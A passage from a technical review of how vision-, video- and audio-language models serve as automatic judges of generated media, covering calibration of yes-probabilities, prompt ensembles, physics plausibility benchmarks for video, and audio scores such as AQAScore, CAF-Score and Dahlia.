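Extreme scores are miscalibrated only if they are wrong too often, and there is very little published evidence on this for generated images. Ramos and colleagues do not report calibration error for any of their eleven backbones.

*Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B to give the probability that another model's answer is correct. It then applied the model to 3,750 generated images, asking whether each accurately depicted its prompt. The AUROC was 0.736 without training on generated images and 0.953 with it. AUROC measures only how well the probabilities rank accurate images above inaccurate ones, so these results don't show whether the probabilities are calibrated.

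Some published averages give a lower bound on the ECE, because it can't be smaller than the difference between the average score and the acceptance rate. In the GenEval 2 study, the ECE of Soft-TIFA's geometric mean was therefore at least 0.136 on images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, where the scores averaged well above the acceptance rate. For verbs such as "chasing", where the scores were far too low, the ECE was at least 0.34.

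These bounds apply to one method on templated prompts. They show that scores built from answer probabilities can be badly calibrated, but they don't show how badly calibrated a typical judge is.

### Rescaling the scores

*Temperature scaling* divides the log-odds by a constant *T*. Values of *T* above 1 pull the probabilities towards 0.5. *Platt scaling*, a logistic fit to human labels, adds an offset:

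calibrated probability = σ(*a* × log-odds + *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*x*))

In our two-bin example, raters accepted 70% of the images scored 0.9 and 25% of those scored 0.2. With *a* = 0.54 and *b* = −0.35, the formula turns 0.9 into 0.70 and 0.2 into 0.25. Temperature scaling can't match both rates, since the temperature that turns 0.9 into 0.70, about 2.6, turns 0.2 into 0.37. Temperature scaling also can't remove a yes-bias, because it never moves a score across 0.5.

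Neither method changes the ranking as long as *a* is positive and we use the same *a* and *b* for all images. When Hayes and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the confidence that language models stated in their own answers, the ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.034 and the AUROC stayed at 0.610.

They also tried *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases. It lowered the ECE to 0.009 and raised the AUROC to 0.644. A step function can't reverse the order of two scores, but it can make them equal, which raises the AUROC if the tied pairs were in the wrong order more often than the right one. The resulting score was nearly perfectly calibrated, but it was still far less useful than their trained model, which had an ECE of 0.107 and an AUROC of 0.863.

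The trained model's ranking carried over to new language models much better than its calibration did. On answers from four language models that it had not seen in training, its AUROC was still 0.810, but its ECE was 0.259. Platt scaling with only 100 labelled examples reduced the ECE to 0.076.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) warns that a calibration mapping fitted to a model's early outputs becomes invalid as training changes what the model produces. A new image generator or a new type of prompt could also make the mapping invalid.

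When a decomposed score averages yes-probabilities from several questions, rescaling each probability before averaging can change how images rank. Suppose image A gets 0.99 and 0.50 on two questions and image B gets 0.80 and 0.72. B has the higher average, 0.76 against 0.745. If we first apply a temperature of 2 to each probability, the averages become 0.70 for A and 0.64 for B, so A ranks higher. Rescaling only the final average does not change the ranking.

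More flexible fits can also change the ranking. *LLM-Rubric* (2025), a method for judging text, feeds a judge's answer probabilities on several questions into a small network that predicts how a particular person would respond. The same judge's probabilities can therefore produce different rankings for different raters.

### Averaging over prompt wordings

We can also ask the same question in several wordings and average the probabilities. If an image gets 0.98 with one wording and 0.60 with another, the average of 0.79 reflects uncertainty that the first wording alone would not show. Averaging can also change the ranking. A second image that gets 0.85 with both wordings ranks below the first image with the first wording but above it on average.

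*Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* (Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of this approach for generated images. Its judge, GPT-4o, chooses between two images made from the same prompt. The supplement includes a sample instruction to act as a technical expert, consider composition, lighting and artifacts, and reply with a single letter. The study therefore measures the calibration of a preference between two images, not of a yes-probability for one.

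An earlier text-only method, Bayesian Prompt Ensembles, gives each instruction a fixed weight, which is higher if the instruction led the judge to give the human choices a high probability. The new method lets the weights depend on the images:

1. Convert unlabelled images into vectors with CLIP and sort them into groups of similar images.
2. Use a few human-labelled pairs to learn a separate set of instruction weights for each group. Each pair counts more for the groups it resembles.
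3. For a new pair, measure its similarity to each group and average the judge's probabilities with the corresponding weights.

In symbols, with *g* for a group and *k* for an instruction:

P(choice | images) = Σ_g P(*g* | images) × Σ_k *w*_gk × P(choice | images, instruction *k*)

An additional term in the training objective keeps the weights from collapsing onto a single instruction.

The main test used HPSv2, a collection of about 800,000 human choices between generated images. Its test set has 14,400 pairs, formed from nine images for each of 400 prompts. The table shows the results with ten instructions and 20 labelled pairs.

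| Method | ECE | F1 | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One instruction, chosen at random | 0.260 | 0.526 | 66.7% | 0.780 |
| The best instruction on the labelled pairs | 0.127 | 0.763 | 81.2% | 0.897 |
| Plain average of ten | 0.142 | 0.764 | 80.4% | 0.897 |
| Text-only Bayesian weights | 0.114 | 0.753 | 81.0% | 0.897 |
| Weights that depend on the images | 0.091 | 0.778 | 82.0% | 0.900 |

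Averaging ten instructions gave much better calibration and ranking than using a random one. The image-dependent weights reduced the ECE by 36% compared with the plain average but hardly changed the AUROC. The text-only method had a lower F1 score than the plain average but slightly higher accuracy, so its decisions weren't clearly worse.

It's less certain that matching instructions to images explains the gain, because the ECE was almost the same with four groups (0.090) as with 64 (0.091). The published formulas also differ in how often they count the term that keeps the weights even. The new method counts it once for every labelled pair, while the text-only method counts it only once in total.

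Suppose two instructions give the human choices average log-probabilities of −0.4 and −0.5 over 20 pairs. The text-only formula gives the instructions weights of 88% and 12%, while the new formula with a single group gives them 52% and 48%, so part of the improvement may come from more even weights. However, Slyman and colleagues state that their method with one group is the same as the text-only method, so their code may not follow the printed formula.

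They also tested the judge on pairs of images that had the same caption but showed people of different backgrounds. An unbiased judge should have no preference, so its confidence should be 50%. The plain average was the least overconfident at 66%, followed by the new method at 70%, the text-only method at 71% and single instructions at 83% to 84%.

### Pass marks, averages and the choice of the best image

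We can use calibrated probabilities to set a pass mark. If accepting a bad image is nine times as harmful as rejecting a good one, we should accept an image when its probability of being good is above 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. With the judge in our two-bin example, however, 30 of every 100 images scored near 0.9 would be bad, instead of the expected 10.

We can still find a workable pass mark without calibrating the scores. We take a set of human-rated images, sort them by score, and look for the point above which 90% are acceptable. This requires only that the judge ranks images well, but the mark may be wrong if we change the backbone, the wording of the question or the generator.

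A judge can also decide the clear cases and leave the rest to people. Slyman and colleagues found that their method made the fewest errors whatever share of cases it decided. That comparison depends only on how well the confidence scores separate right choices from wrong ones. If the scores are also calibrated, we can use them to estimate the error rate at a given threshold.

A benchmark average can be wrong even if the judge ranks every image correctly. Suppose people would accept each of generator X's images with probability 0.7, and generator Y's with probability 0.95 for half the images and 0.5 for the rest. The correct averages are 0.70 for X and 0.725 for Y. An overconfident judge that triples all the log-odds would give X 0.93 and Y 0.75, wrongly ranking X above Y. If nearly all the scores are close to 0 or 1, the average is little more than the share of images the judge would accept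 in a written verdict.

Miscalibration doesn't matter when choosing the best of several images for one prompt, as long as it doesn't change their ranking. But it makes comparisons across prompts less reliable if the judge's bias varies from prompt to prompt.

To estimate what rating people would give an image, we can compute a range of likely ratings instead of a single score. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) did this for judges that rate other models' answers to visual tasks. The ranges were meant to contain the human rating 90% of the time, which required 68.8% of them to cover more than three quarters of the scale. For the worst answers, coverage was slightly below the target, at 88.9%, because the judges rated poor answers too highly.

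### Correlations don't measure calibration

The studies that compare judges with human ratings mostly report correlations, which can't reveal miscalibration. Even Pearson correlation, which depends on the spacing of scores as well as their order, stays the same if we linearly rescale all scores from 0–1 to 0.9–1.

Miscalibration is even harder to see in the Pearson correlation that Ramos and colleagues compute, because they first fit an S-shaped curve that corrects much of the distortion a calibration test should detect. A judge can have a high correlation after this fit even if its original scores are useless as probabilities.

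### Does probability scoring "improve calibration"?

Papers use the word "calibration" for several things. *KathaTrace* (2026), which evaluates generated visual stories, groups accuracy, rank correlation, pairwise agreement and ECE under "human-judge calibration". *Aligning Human Sense* (2026) describes its rewards for generated videos as calibrated and tests its reward model by how often the model picks the better of two videos, which is a test of ranking.

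In *AtelierEval* (2026), calibration means using a rating scale the way experts do. Without help, the judges gave too many images 4 or 5 out of 5. Showing GPT-5.4 three similar examples with expert ratings reduced its average error from 0.74 to 0.33 points and raised its rank correlation from 0.55 to 0.81. The judge writes its ratings as text, so this improvement does not involve token probabilities.

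A probability can easily be better calibrated, in the strict sense, than a verdict treated as 0 or 1. If such verdicts are right 80% of the time, their expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.2. If the judge makes the same errors but always gives a probability of 0.95 or 0.05, the ECE is 0.15. The improvement nearly disappears as the probabilities get closer to 0 or 1.

Yes-probabilities are calibrated if, for example, people accept 90% of the images scored 0.9. For most judges, the only way to test this is to compare the scores with human labels. The evidence cited for calling yes-probabilities "better calibrated" than written verdicts usually shows only that they rank images more finely and often agree better with human ratings.

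## Does the method carry over to video?

The simplest way to score a video is to treat it as a set of images. Lin and colleagues took frames at regular intervals and averaged their VQAScores. They tested this on generated videos that people had rated from 1 to 5. With CLIP-FlanT5 as the judge, pairwise accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 61.4% for T2VScore-A, which splits the prompt into questions and has GPT-4's vision model answer them.

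The methods were almost equal on the other two measures, with Pearson correlations of 0.491 and 0.486 and Kendall correlations of 0.371 and 0.360. The lead is therefore mainly in the measure that includes tie calibration, which can make fine-grained scores look better than they are. With LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, the averaged score had higher pairwise accuracy (63.7%) than T2VScore-A but lower correlations.

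Four frames worked nearly as well as the 36 that the benchmark provides. The human ratings probably depended mostly on things that any frame shows, such as the objects and the setting.

### What an average over frames can't see

Suppose the prompt is "an egg rolls off a table and breaks", and four frames of a correct video get yes-probabilities of 0.30, 0.60, 0.80 and 0.70. The average is 0.60. A second video shows the same frames in reverse, so the shell joins back together and the egg rises onto the table. Its average is also 0.60, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the frames.

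The average can also penalise the correct video, because the method compares each frame with the whole prompt and no single frame can show the whole event. A video frozen on the egg tipping over the edge might score 0.80 in every frame and beat one in which the egg falls. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that VQAScore doesn't evaluate motion.

To judge the order of events, a model has to receive the frames together and in sequence, so that it can use earlier frames when it processes later ones.

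### One question about all the frames

*UVE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the judge 16 frames of a video, a description of one aspect (such as how natural the motion looks), and a yes/no question about that aspect. The score is P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), the same renormalised yes-probability used for images. To evaluate a different aspect, we only have to change the text.

The UVE-Bench test has 1,230 videos of about five seconds, mostly from eight generators released in 2024, and 4,042 human preferences covering 15 aspects. For each pair, people judged one video better, both good or both bad. They discarded pairs they weren't sure about, so the test leaves out the closest decisions.

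When people preferred one video, the judge gets the point only if it gave that video the higher score. When they called both good, it gets full credit only if both scores are at least 0.8, and when they called both bad, only if both are at most 0.4. The result depends on how high the scores are as well as their order. Raising the threshold for "good" from 0.7 to 0.9 lowered the result for Qwen2-VL-7B from 74.4 to 66.3, although the judge's scores stayed the same.

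Wang and colleagues tested 18 models in all. The table shows four of the stronger ones on seven aspects.

| Aspect | Random scores | Qwen2-VL-72B | InternVL2.5-78B | GPT-4o | Seed1.5-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects and scene match the prompt | 48.3 | 95.0 | 95.5 | 89.6 | 94.2 |
| Motion matches the prompt | 48.6 | 81.8 | 79.3 | 77.2 | 79.0 |
| Amount of subject motion | 49.5 | 92.6 | 86.6 | 84.3 | 91.2 |
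| Aesthetic quality | 48.1 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 84.2 | 88.8 |
| Consistent appearance over time | 48.6 | 58.0 | 65.2 | 79.8 | 78.6 |
| Correct structure of bodies and objects | 49.0 | 60.2 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 66.8 |
| Natural motion | 48.2 | 48.9 | 61.8 | 54.0 | 59.5 |

The method carries over well for judging whether a video matches its prompt, but the judges are poor at noticing unnatural motion and wrong structure, such as a hand with six fingers. A single frame can show a sixth finger, so their weakness isn't limited to errors that develop across frames.

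On natural motion, LLaVA-OneVision-72B scored 39.9, below chance. Video-LLaVA, an older model with only 7 billion parameters, scored 55.5. Wang and colleagues attribute its higher score to its vision encoder, which was built for video instead of separate frames. Such an encoder may help, but InternVL2.5-78B scored higher than Video-LLaVA without one.

Wang and colleagues also had Qwen2-VL-72B rate the temporal quality of 204 real videos. These averaged 78.0 out of 100, well above videos from the generators Open-Sora 1.2 (59.7) and CogVideoX-5B (67.3) but barely above those from the newer HunyuanVideo (77.1).

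### Other answer words and written scores

Wang and colleagues also compared pairs of words for getting the score. With Qwen2-VL-7B, "good" and "bad" worked better than "yes" and "no" for the quality of single frames and of changes over time, while "yes" and "no" worked better for the amount of movement. Choosing the pair to suit each aspect gave the best overall result. On three other models, including Qwen2-VL-72B, the choice of pair made little difference.

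Written scores from 0 to 100 did clearly worse than probabilities on all four models. This may be partly because the test gives no credit for a tie when people preferred one video. The question also changed with the readout, so we can't attribute the whole difference to the probabilities.

The wording of the question had a surprisingly large effect. Asking Qwen2-VL-7B whether a video was bad in some respect instead of good, and swapping "yes" and "no" in the formula to match, lowered its result for prompt match from 85.4 to 16.9. That is far below random, so the judge mostly ranked the videos backwards, perhaps because it answered "yes" to well-matched videos whichever question it was asked. Averaging two opposite questions, which can reduce a yes-bias, would make such a judge worse. For the quality of changes over time, the negative question did slightly better (55.0 against 51.1).

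### Rating each video or comparing two

A judge can also see both videos at once and choose one of four options: first better, second better, both good or both bad. People agreed with the reference answers 88.0% of the time, compared with 54.6% for the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 25% expected from random guessing.

Wang and colleagues then derived the same choice from a separate yes-probability for each video. If the two probabilities differ by more than 0.05, or if either lies between 0.4 and 0.8, the video with the higher probability is judged better. Otherwise the videos are judged both good or both bad. For example, the first video is judged better if the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.90, but both are judged good if they are 0.97 and 0.94.

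This worked much better than direct comparison for Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, but helped the 72- and 78-billion-parameter versions little or not at all. The researchers suspect that small models are bad at comparing videos. But the direct choice was a written verdict, while the derived one used probabilities, so the small models may have done better because of the probabilities. With images, Chang and colleagues used probabilities in both formats and found that pairs did better than separate ratings. The same test on videos would show which explanation is right.

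### Physics: near chance even with probabilities

Judges struggle most with physical plausibility. In *PhysicsLENS*, Milkey, Sagar and colleagues (2026) had ten open models judge 439 generated videos of robots pouring, wiping, pushing and grasping. Each judge saw eight frames per video (four for Llama-4-Scout) and gave a rating from 1 to 4. They computed the expected rating from the probabilities of the first answer token, so errors in parsing a written answer can't explain the poor results.

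They tried two questions. The standard one is how physically plausible the video is. The other lists particular errors, such as objects passing through each other, vanishing, floating or moving with nothing touching them, and tells the judge to ignore whether the robot succeeds and how much it moves. The table gives the AUROC for telling plausible from implausible videos on the 320 videos with ordinary prompts.

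| Judge | Standard question | Question about physics errors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| InternVL3-14B | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 0.45 | 0.66 |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

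The targeted question helped eight of the ten judges, probably because the standard question can lead judges to mark down a robot that does nothing. Robots often barely moved in videos from MAGI, one of the four generators, yet people gave MAGI's videos the highest average plausibility. The targeted question also helped outside robotics, raising the AUROC of Qwen3-VL-32B from 0.645 to 0.720 on 926 videos from VideoPhy-2, a benchmark of everyday physics.

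Only one person rated each robot video, so we don't know how closely a second person would have agreed. Differences between generators account for some of the agreement between the judges and the human ratings. For the 119 videos whose prompts stated a hidden property, Milkey and colleagues scored each video with its generator's average human rating. These averages alone reached 0.72 for plausibility, slightly more than the 0.71 of their full system, which combines all ten judges with motion measurements. Qwen3-VL-32B with the targeted question reached 0.76.

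A hidden property is one that the first frame doesn't show, for example that the tea in an ordinary pot is as thick as molasses. People rated 47 of the 119 videos as plausible, but 34 of those didn't follow the stated property. MAGI, whose robots often stayed nearly still, generated 21 of the 34. The judges were barely better than chance at detecting whether a video followed the property, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.62, even though the question stated the property and what should happen.

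The researchers measured motion by tracking points on the objects and recording, among other things, how many disappeared inside the picture rather than at its edge, a sign that an object had vanished. Adding these measurements raised the judges' average AUROC for hidden properties from 0.57 to 0.70, but the measurements alone reached 0.69, so the judges contributed almost nothing. For plausibility on ordinary prompts, adding the measurements to the targeted question helped the weakest judges but made no real difference to Qwen3-VL-32B (0.75 without, 0.74 with).

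### Rubrics and trained judges

*PhyRubric* (Chen, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses a checklist written for each prompt before anyone has seen a video. For a prompt in which someone switches on a desk lamp, each physics item describes what should happen and which visible signs count as a failure. The most serious failure sets the maximum score, from 1 for an impossible scene to 4 for a small visual flaw, and each further failure worse than a small flaw subtracts a point. If the lamp lights before anyone touches the switch, the maximum is 2. If the desk under it also stays dark, the score drops to 1.

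Pothiraj and colleagues take a related approach in *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026). According to Milkey and colleagues, a vision-language model generates a graph of questions that helps locate the failure.

An item can also be marked "not shown". This matters because a video that leaves out the event can be free of physical errors. A quarter of the 2,433 videos in PhyRubric's benchmark never showed the event. Counting these as free of errors would have raised every open generator's physics score by 0.16 to 0.59 points out of 5. A high probability that a video is physically plausible is therefore informative only together with a score for how well the video matches the prompt.

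The study also compared existing judges with PhyRubric-Judge, which Chen and colleagues trained from Qwen3-VL-8B. Every judge rated the videos from 1 to 5, and the comparison used the expected ratings rather than the written ones. The table gives the AUROC for separating videos with human-verified scores of 4 or 5 from the rest.

| Judge | Training for judging | Prompt match | Physics |
|---|---|---|---|
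| Qwen3-VL-8B | none | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | none | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| VideoPhy-2-AutoEval | human ratings | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | none | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| PhyRubric-Judge | labels from an AI annotator | 0.84 | 0.68 |

Without training, the Qwen judges judged prompt match fairly well but were close to chance on physics, and making the model almost 30 times larger barely helped. VideoPhy-2-AutoEval, trained on 62,000 human annotations, did somewhat better on physics. PhyRubric-Judge did better still after training on about 3,600 videos. But its labels came from an AI annotator built on Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked each video against its rubric.

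This doesn't show that AI labels are better than human ones. The two judges started from different models, and the same AI annotator also drafted the benchmark's labels, which people then checked. If the checkers missed some of its mistakes, a judge trained on its labels would be marked correct for repeating them.

PhyRubric-Judge did almost as well on physics with generators it hadn't seen in training (0.67) as with familiar ones (0.69). Leaving mechanics out of the training data lowered its AUROC on mechanics from 0.72 to 0.67. It seems to have learned something general, but an AUROC of 0.68 still means it ranks about one in three pairs of good and bad videos the wrong way round.

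### Measuring the motion instead

We can also measure the motion in a video directly instead of asking a model about it. In *PVBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) use specialised vision models to outline objects, track them through the video and estimate their distance from the camera. From the resulting paths they calculate speeds, rotations, momentum and energy, then score each video from 1 to 5 based on how far these deviate from the expected values. They set the thresholds by hand, and some are lenient, so a collision with a momentum error of 40% still gets 4 points.

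On the same physical dimensions, these scores had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings, compared with 0.14 for ratings that a multimodal model gave directly. The model apparently wrote its ratings as text, and 73.7% of them were the maximum. At that rate, about 54% of all pairs tie at the top, so the readout may explain some of the failure. An expected rating might have separated some of the tied videos, but the researchers didn't test one. It probably wouldn't have closed the gap, since the untrained judges in the PhyRubric study were close to chance on physics even with expected ratings.

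The 0.84 is also more favorable than the results of the benchmark's main validation. The correlation there was 0.77 with all 25 physical dimensions pooled, but the average of the 25 separate correlations was only 0.64. A judge's pooled correlation can be higher if its scores reflect that generated videos break some laws more often than others.

Measurement did badly on object persistence (a correlation of 0.13) and continuous motion (0.24), although both seem well suited to it. The researchers attribute low values like these mainly to videos in which they couldn't observe the relevant quantity. A tracker can easily lose an object that passes behind another, and the result looks much like an object vanishing.

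Four of the 25 dimensions (materials, heat, changes of state and electromagnetism) involve no measurement. Instead, Qwen3.8-27B writes a rating after specific checks, such as whether heat spreads in the right direction. These ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.78 to 0.87. Each correlation is based on only 15 videos, so the true values could be much lower. Still, they suggest that a written rating can work for physics if the question is specific enough, and that the 0.14 doesn't generalize to all written ratings.

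### Which errors would a better readout expose?

A better readout helps when the judge detects a problem but would still answer "yes". In video, this is most plausible for prompt match and visible quality, where judges already do well.

The method can't catch an error that falls between the sampled frames. In one of PhyRubric's examples, a spoon jumps to a new place between 1.50 and 1.62 seconds. Sixteen frames from a five-second video are about a third of a second apart, so they may show the spoon in two places without showing whether it moved there or jumped. To catch such errors, PhyRubric's AI annotator scans the whole video, then examines the suspicious moment at the full frame rate. A judge given a fixed set of frames would need more frames from around the event.

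When the frames show the error but the judge focuses on something else, such as whether the robot succeeded, a targeted question is the easiest thing to try, and we can still read its answer as a probability. Detecting structural errors, such as extra fingers, seems to need better perception, because UVE's judges did poorly on them even with a specific question.

For quantities such as speed or energy, measurement is better than a judge's estimate, provided that the tracker doesn't lose the object. Judges estimate the amount of movement in a video well, but in UVE's test a simple measure based on optical flow, the displacement of pixels from frame to frame, scored slightly higher than the best judge (87.8 versus 86.5).

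Some errors can't be detected from the video. If a prompt describes a very heavy box and the robot never touches it, the video contains no evidence about the box's weight, so neither a judge nor a measurement can tell whether the generator took the weight into account.

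## Does the method carry over to audio?

Suppose a prompt asks for a dog that barks twice before a car starts, while a woman laughs and a baby cries. An audio judge has to check which sounds occur, in what order and how often. It also has to match each sound to its source, because a laughing baby and a crying woman would be wrong even though the clip has both laughter and crying.

### What CLAP similarity misses

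The usual automatic measure is CLAP (contrastive language-audio pretraining) similarity, which works like CLIPScore but uses an audio encoder instead of an image encoder.

CompA tests this measure in the same way as Winoground. Each example has two clips and two captions that differ in the order of events or in which source has which quality. In *AQAScore*, Kuan, Chang and Lee (2026) ran five standard versions of CLAP on it. These versions earned the group point on 2% to 5% of the order examples and 4% to 11% of the attribute examples, while random scores would earn it on 17%. CompA-CLAP, a version trained for such distinctions, reached 34% on order and 15% on attributes.

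Another problem is that CLAP accepts only a few seconds of audio at a time. *CAF-Score* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) scores overlapping windows of 7 or 10 seconds and keeps the highest score, since averaging would dilute the effect of a brief sound. But the highest-scoring window can't show the order of sounds that fall in different windows.

### AQAScore, a yes-probability for sound

Kuan and colleagues adapted VQAScore to models that accept audio. They ask the model "Does this audio contain the sound events described by the text", followed by the prompt and a request to answer yes or no. Their score, AQAScore, is the probability of "yes" divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no".

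The AQAScore paper compares AQAScore with human ratings of generated clips from RELATE (0 to 10) and PAM (1 to 5). The table gives rank correlations with these human ratings for AQAScore and for ratings that the same models wrote as text.

| Backbone | RELATE, yes-probability | RELATE, written | PAM, yes-probability | PAM, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.453 | 0.260 | 0.560 | 0.367 |
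| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.556 | 0.397 | 0.589 | 0.395 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.508 | 0.361 | 0.538 | 0.210 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, reasoning version | 0.474 | 0.122 | 0.587 | 0.053 |
| Audio Flamingo 3, chat version | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.435 | 0.037 |

The yes-probability did better than the written rating in all ten comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose probabilities the researchers couldn't access, wrote ratings with correlations of only 0.388 and 0.293. The written ratings and the yes-probabilities came from different questions, so the gap isn't due to the probabilities alone.

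The best of the five CLAP versions reached 0.432 on RELATE and 0.477 on PAM. Lee and colleagues also tested M2D-CLAP, which reached 0.457 on RELATE and 0.548 on PAM. With its best backbone, AQAScore beats the best of the five CLAP versions by 0.112 on PAM, but it beats M2D-CLAP by only 0.041.

For Baton, people accepted or rejected audio clips generated from prompts with two or three sounds. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, AQAScore had an AUROC of 0.69 for two sounds and 0.65 for three, compared with 0.58 and 0.63 for the best CLAP versions. Written verdicts had an AUROC of 0.50 with every backbone. A judge that gives nearly every clip the same verdict would get this result, though the paper doesn't report how often each judge accepted a clip.

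AQAScore was only slightly better than CLAP at picking the better of two clips from RELATE. It was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the best CLAP version. The percentages suggest there were 420 pairs, so the difference would be about seven pairs.

AQAScore's advantage over CLAP is clearest on CompA. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, it earned the group point on 46% of the order examples and 25% of the attribute examples. The chat version of Audio Flamingo 3 earned it on only 14% and 4%. None of these tests separately measures how often a sound occurs.

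An earlier paper, *SCORE* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2025), uses the name AQAScore for a slightly different score, so figures from the two papers aren't interchangeable. *SCORE* defines it as the probability Audio Flamingo 3 assigns to "yes" when asked whether the audio contains the prompt. Jung, Kim and colleagues used the score to evaluate a method for selecting generated clips and didn't compare it with human ratings.

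### When the judge chooses between captions

The probability of "yes" can instead be less accurate than a written verdict when the judge has to choose between two captions for one recording. Kuan and colleagues asked the judge whether the first caption described the sounds better than the second, and used the probability of "yes" to determine its choice. On one set of recordings, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B chose correctly 73.8% of the time with this method and 84.6% when it wrote its choice.

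The wording explains at least part of this. Across six versions of the comparative question, the accuracy of the yes-probability ranged from 56.5% to 85.0%. Wording mattered much less for the question about a single clip, where nine versions gave correlations between 0.516 and 0.565 on RELATE with the 7B model.

The judge tended to favour captions that listed every event, while people often preferred a short summary, such as one describing a man speaking and running a machine.

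### One rating, two readouts

CAF-Score compares readouts more cleanly because the model, question and clip stay the same. The judge writes a rating between 0.0 and 1.0, such as 0.85. Lee and colleagues either parse that number or replace each decimal digit with its expected value, calculated from the token probabilities of the same answer. The table gives rank correlations with human ratings.

| Backbone | RELATE, written | RELATE, expected | PAM, written | PAM, expected |
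|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 0.341 | 0.408 | 0.364 | 0.411 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.316 | 0.407 | 0.299 | 0.429 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.111 | 0.216 | 0.089 | 0.194 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 0.348 | 0.451 | 0.384 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, reasoning version | 0.279 | 0.246 | 0.362 | 0.351 |

As with images, using the probabilities instead of the written ratings helped all four models that answered directly and slightly hurt the one that reasoned first. Ties in the written ratings probably explain the gain. When the researchers used ratings to choose between captions, Audio Flamingo 3's written ratings tied on more than half of the pairs.

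We can combine these figures with those for AQAScore to estimate how much the readout matters. With Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on RELATE, the written rating reached 0.316, the expected rating 0.407 and AQAScore 0.556. The readout therefore accounts for 0.091 of the 0.240 gain, or 38%, and the rest comes from the different question and instructions. This estimate is rough, since Kuan and colleagues' written rating, which was worded differently, reached 0.397 on the same model.

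An expected rating doesn't always beat CLAP either, since M2D-CLAP alone scored higher than every expected rating in the table. CAF-Score therefore adds the two, weighting CLAP at 0.8 and the expected rating at 0.2. With M2D-CLAP and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the sum reached 0.517 on RELATE and 0.598 on PAM. AQAScore on the same backbone was higher on RELATE and slightly lower on PAM.

### Dahlia and the shape of the distribution

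In *Dahlia*, Koyama, Nishimaki and colleagues (2026) argue that a plain expected rating can be biased. The judge's probabilities have one peak for some clips and several for others, and a model may give certain number tokens higher probability whatever it is rating. In their example, the prompt asks for speech while a plate rattles, but the clip has speech followed by something like typing. People rated the clip 6 out of 10, while the judge, Qwen3-Omni-30B, gave unusually high probabilities to 1 and 8.

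The peak at 1 may have a simpler cause, which is that Qwen's tokenizers normally split numbers into single digits, so the answer "10" also starts with the token "1". Suppose the token "1" has a probability of 0.4 and "8" has 0.6. The expected rating is 5.2 if "1" means 1, but 8.8 if it is the start of "10". Koyama and colleagues don't explain how they distinguish a rating of 1 from a rating of 10.

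Dahlia corrects the distribution before averaging it:

1. The judge rates the clip from 0 to 10, considering which sounds occur and whether their order is right. Dahlia takes the logits of all eleven ratings.
2. Two other models, which stay unchanged during training, turn the clip and the prompt into vectors. A trained layer shortens each to 64 numbers. The matching features are these two vectors, their absolute difference and their elementwise product.
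3. A small transformer network processes the eleven ratings and the matching features together. It predicts the centre and width of a bell curve *q* over the ratings, a temperature *τ* and a mixing weight *λ*.
4. Dahlia blends the judge's logits with the bell curve, applies softmax and takes the expected rating.

The blending formula for each rating *i* is

new logit(*i*) = *λ* × judge's logit(*i*) / *τ* + (1 − *λ*) × log *q*(*i*)

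The network learns from human ratings by minimising the squared error. Koyama and colleagues used the training and test parts of three collections of rated clips, XACLE, RELATE and Clotho. The table gives rank correlations for Dahlia, for the same judge's written rating, and for versions of Dahlia with parts removed.

| Version | XACLE | RELATE | Clotho |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rating, no training | 0.434 | 0.392 | 0.487 |
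| Trained on the judge's distribution only | 0.567 | 0.514 | 0.565 |
| Trained on the matching features only | 0.484 | 0.518 | 0.455 |
| Trained on both, without blending | 0.637 | 0.590 | 0.604 |
| Dahlia | 0.651 | 0.600 | 0.635 |

Most of Dahlia's gain comes from training on both kinds of input. Blending adds only 0.010 to 0.031, and its gain on RELATE is no larger than the variation between training runs.

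Koyama and colleagues never test the plain expected rating, so their results don't show how biased it is. On RELATE, training on the judge's distribution alone gave 0.514, below the 0.556 of AQAScore, which uses no training and a smaller backbone. The comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that a well-chosen yes/no question can matter more than correcting the distribution of a rating. Recovering the information lost by averaging requires human ratings for training, and the correction may not suit new generators.

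In *Investigation of generalization to unseen audio generation models*, Okamoto, Tonami and colleagues (2026) show how serious that problem can be. They divided XACLE's eight generators into two groups of four and trained a simpler predictor of prompt match on each group. On clips from the second group, the predictor trained on that group had a rank correlation of 0.393, while the one trained on the first group had 0.144. A small classifier, given the predictor's internal representation of the audio, could identify more than 90% of the time which of four generators had made a clip. They didn't test Dahlia, whose large pretrained judge may make it more robust.

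### Judges of generated music

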